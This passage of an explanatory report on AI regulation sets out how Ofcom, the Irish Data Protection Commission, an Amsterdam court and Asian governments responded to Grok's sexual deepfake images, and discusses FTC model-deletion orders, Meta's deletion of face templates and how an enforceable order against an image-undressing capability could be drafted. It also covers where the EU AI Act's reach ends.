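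Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation of X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Under the Online Safety Act, X had to assess the risk of illegal material, protect people in Britain from it and remove it quickly. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the Act applied to chatbots. The investigation therefore covered Grok on X, where image generation was already most restricted, but not the standalone service, where reporters could still generate the images.

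Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X's handling of personal data in the EU, opened an inquiry in February to determine whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, had built in protections, and had assessed the impact beforehand. Under this approach, the photograph of the woman at the wedding is her personal data, so the rules can cover a picture of her in a bikini as well as a nude. However, the inquiry concerned pictures made and published on X.

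A court in Amsterdam came closest to banning the harm itself. In March, it ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it violated the order. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, had brought the case. Lawyers for the companies argued that they could not prevent all abuse, but Offlimits had made such a video shortly before the hearing. The court let xAI choose how to stop the images.

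Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and the Philippines followed. The blocks were quick, but they also cut off harmless uses, and people could get round them with software that disguised their location. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised or introduced further safeguards, so compliance rested largely on the company's assurances.

| Authority | What it addressed | What counted as compliance |
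|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Grok's functions within X | Adequate assessment and reduction of risks |
| Ofcom | X as a platform | Protecting users from illegal material and removing it |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X's use of personal data through Grok | Lawful processing, with protections built in |
| Amsterdam court | Undressed images of people in the Netherlands | No further images, by whatever method |
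| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Access to Grok as a service | New safeguards or a promise of them |

None of these measures required xAI to change or delete the weights, but they could still be expensive. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing.

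### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against model weights in several cases. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had used some users' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other companies.

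The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and the numerical descriptions it had made of people's faces without consent. It also had to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' photos, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC had used similar wording in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data, but that company was already bankrupt.

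Deleting a model removes a capability from a company only if the company has no other model with the same capability. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had released a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used none of the Ever users' data. It could therefore comply with the FTC's order and still sell face recognition. This was consistent with the FTC's purpose of stopping a company from profiting from data it had no right to use.

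Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct other companies that held copies to do the same. This last requirement is unusual and valuable because it covers copies outside Rite Aid's own systems.

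These cases involved specialised models. Deleting a frontier model would destroy a far more expensive product that millions of people use harmlessly. Separating out what the model learned from the wrongly obtained data would also be difficult, as the experiments on unlearning suggest. A court might still consider deletion if a developer had trained a model on plainly illegal material. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok's model on child sexual abuse material. If a court found them true, it could have a reason to act against the weights regardless of what Grok's filters now block.

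The FTC has recently become more reluctant to restrict AI products. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The order had banned only one function, the writing of customer reviews. The FTC now considered the order an unjustified burden on AI innovation.

### What Facebook deleted in 2021

A company can delete a feature's data and keep the underlying capability, as Facebook's face recognition system shows. The system suggested names for people in photos. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The New York Times reported that Meta would keep DeepFace, the software behind the system.

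A template is a list of numbers that describes a face. If *f* is the model that turns a photograph *x* into such a list, and *t* is a person's stored template, the system recognises the person when the distance

‖*f*(*x*) − *t*‖

is small enough. Meta deleted every *t* but kept *f*. It could no longer match a new photo to a name through this system, but with one labelled photograph of a person it could compute a new template. The FTC's order made Everalbum delete versions of *f* as well.

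Deleting the face templates protected people who objected to Facebook recognising them in strangers' photos, but only for as long as Meta did not rebuild the templates. The deletion did not commit Meta to giving up face recognition. In 2024 Meta began testing it again, to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people get back into their accounts.

The same separation can serve as a legal defence. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was neutral and distinct from its database of faces, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which the paper attributes mainly to differences in privacy law. The company's argument is technically correct, but it matters little to people in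 the database, because Clearview had both parts and used them together.

### What an order would have to specify

An order meant to contain a hazard has to specify the harm, the routes to it, the versions covered and the proof of compliance required. The table applies this to a hypothetical company whose image editor can make people in photos appear undressed.

| Part of the order | Wording that leaves a gap | Wording that closes it |
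|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Disable the edit button" | Make no realistic picture that shows an identifiable person in less clothing than the original photograph, unless that person has agreed |
| Routes | "On the social network" | On every app, website, account and API that runs the company's models, and through resellers and wrappers |
| Versions | "In the current model" | In every version that anyone can still select, in fine-tuned copies and in any replacement |
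| Proof | "Confirm in writing" | Let outsiders test every route, publish the results, and repeat the tests after each significant change |

If a product has six routes, as Grok did, and customers can choose among three versions on each, the order has to cover 18 combinations, but disabling the edit button deals with three of them.

An order that prohibits a result, like the Amsterdam order, avoids much of this drafting. It also covers routes that the company opens later, and it lets the company choose the cheapest effective method. But somebody has to discover the violations, which is hard when people make the pictures in private chats. An order against a particular function is easier to check but also easier to evade. A regulator could combine the two by prohibiting the result and requiring regular tests on a list of known routes.

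The standard of proof needs to be numerical, because a vague one would lead to arguments about every failure. A regulator could, for example, require 3,000 varied and independent attempts on each route with no successes, which would put the success rate below about 0.1% for attempts of that kind. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office could commission such a test itself, because it can appoint independent experts and order companies to keep records and give it access to their systems.

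The penalty also has to exceed what the company gains by delay. At €100,000 a day, a year of violations would cost xAI €36.5 million. The AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion a year, that is

0.05 × €10 billion / 365 ≈ €1.4 million a day

or about fourteen times as much.

### Where a regulator's reach ends

Regulators can enforce such an order against a company that runs the model on its own servers, but they have less power once the weights are public. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to the banned practices, but the undressing ban concerns AI systems, which recital 97 distinguishes from models. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, concludes that it is not obvious whether publishing weights alone falls under the ban. Someone who fine-tunes an open model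 to undress people and offers the finished tool is much more likely to be covered. Under the amendments, companies are expected to respond to misuse of open models, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the models.

The AI Act's ban on using AI to make such images may not cover private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that they may no longer do so. The ban applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a further exemption for purely personal use. A man who runs an open model at home to make a fake nude image of a colleague may therefore be outside the AI Act. He could still be breaking criminal law, but the police would first have to learn what he had done.

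The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A developer can therefore train a model with a dangerous capability and keep it for internal research, and the Commission has no power under the Act to have it withdrawn.

Borders also limit enforcement. The Amsterdam order protected people in the Netherlands, and X's blocks in January varied by country. A regulator that can't reach an undressing site abroad may still be able to act against the companies that lead people to it. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that, as the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing such apps from spreading on their platforms.
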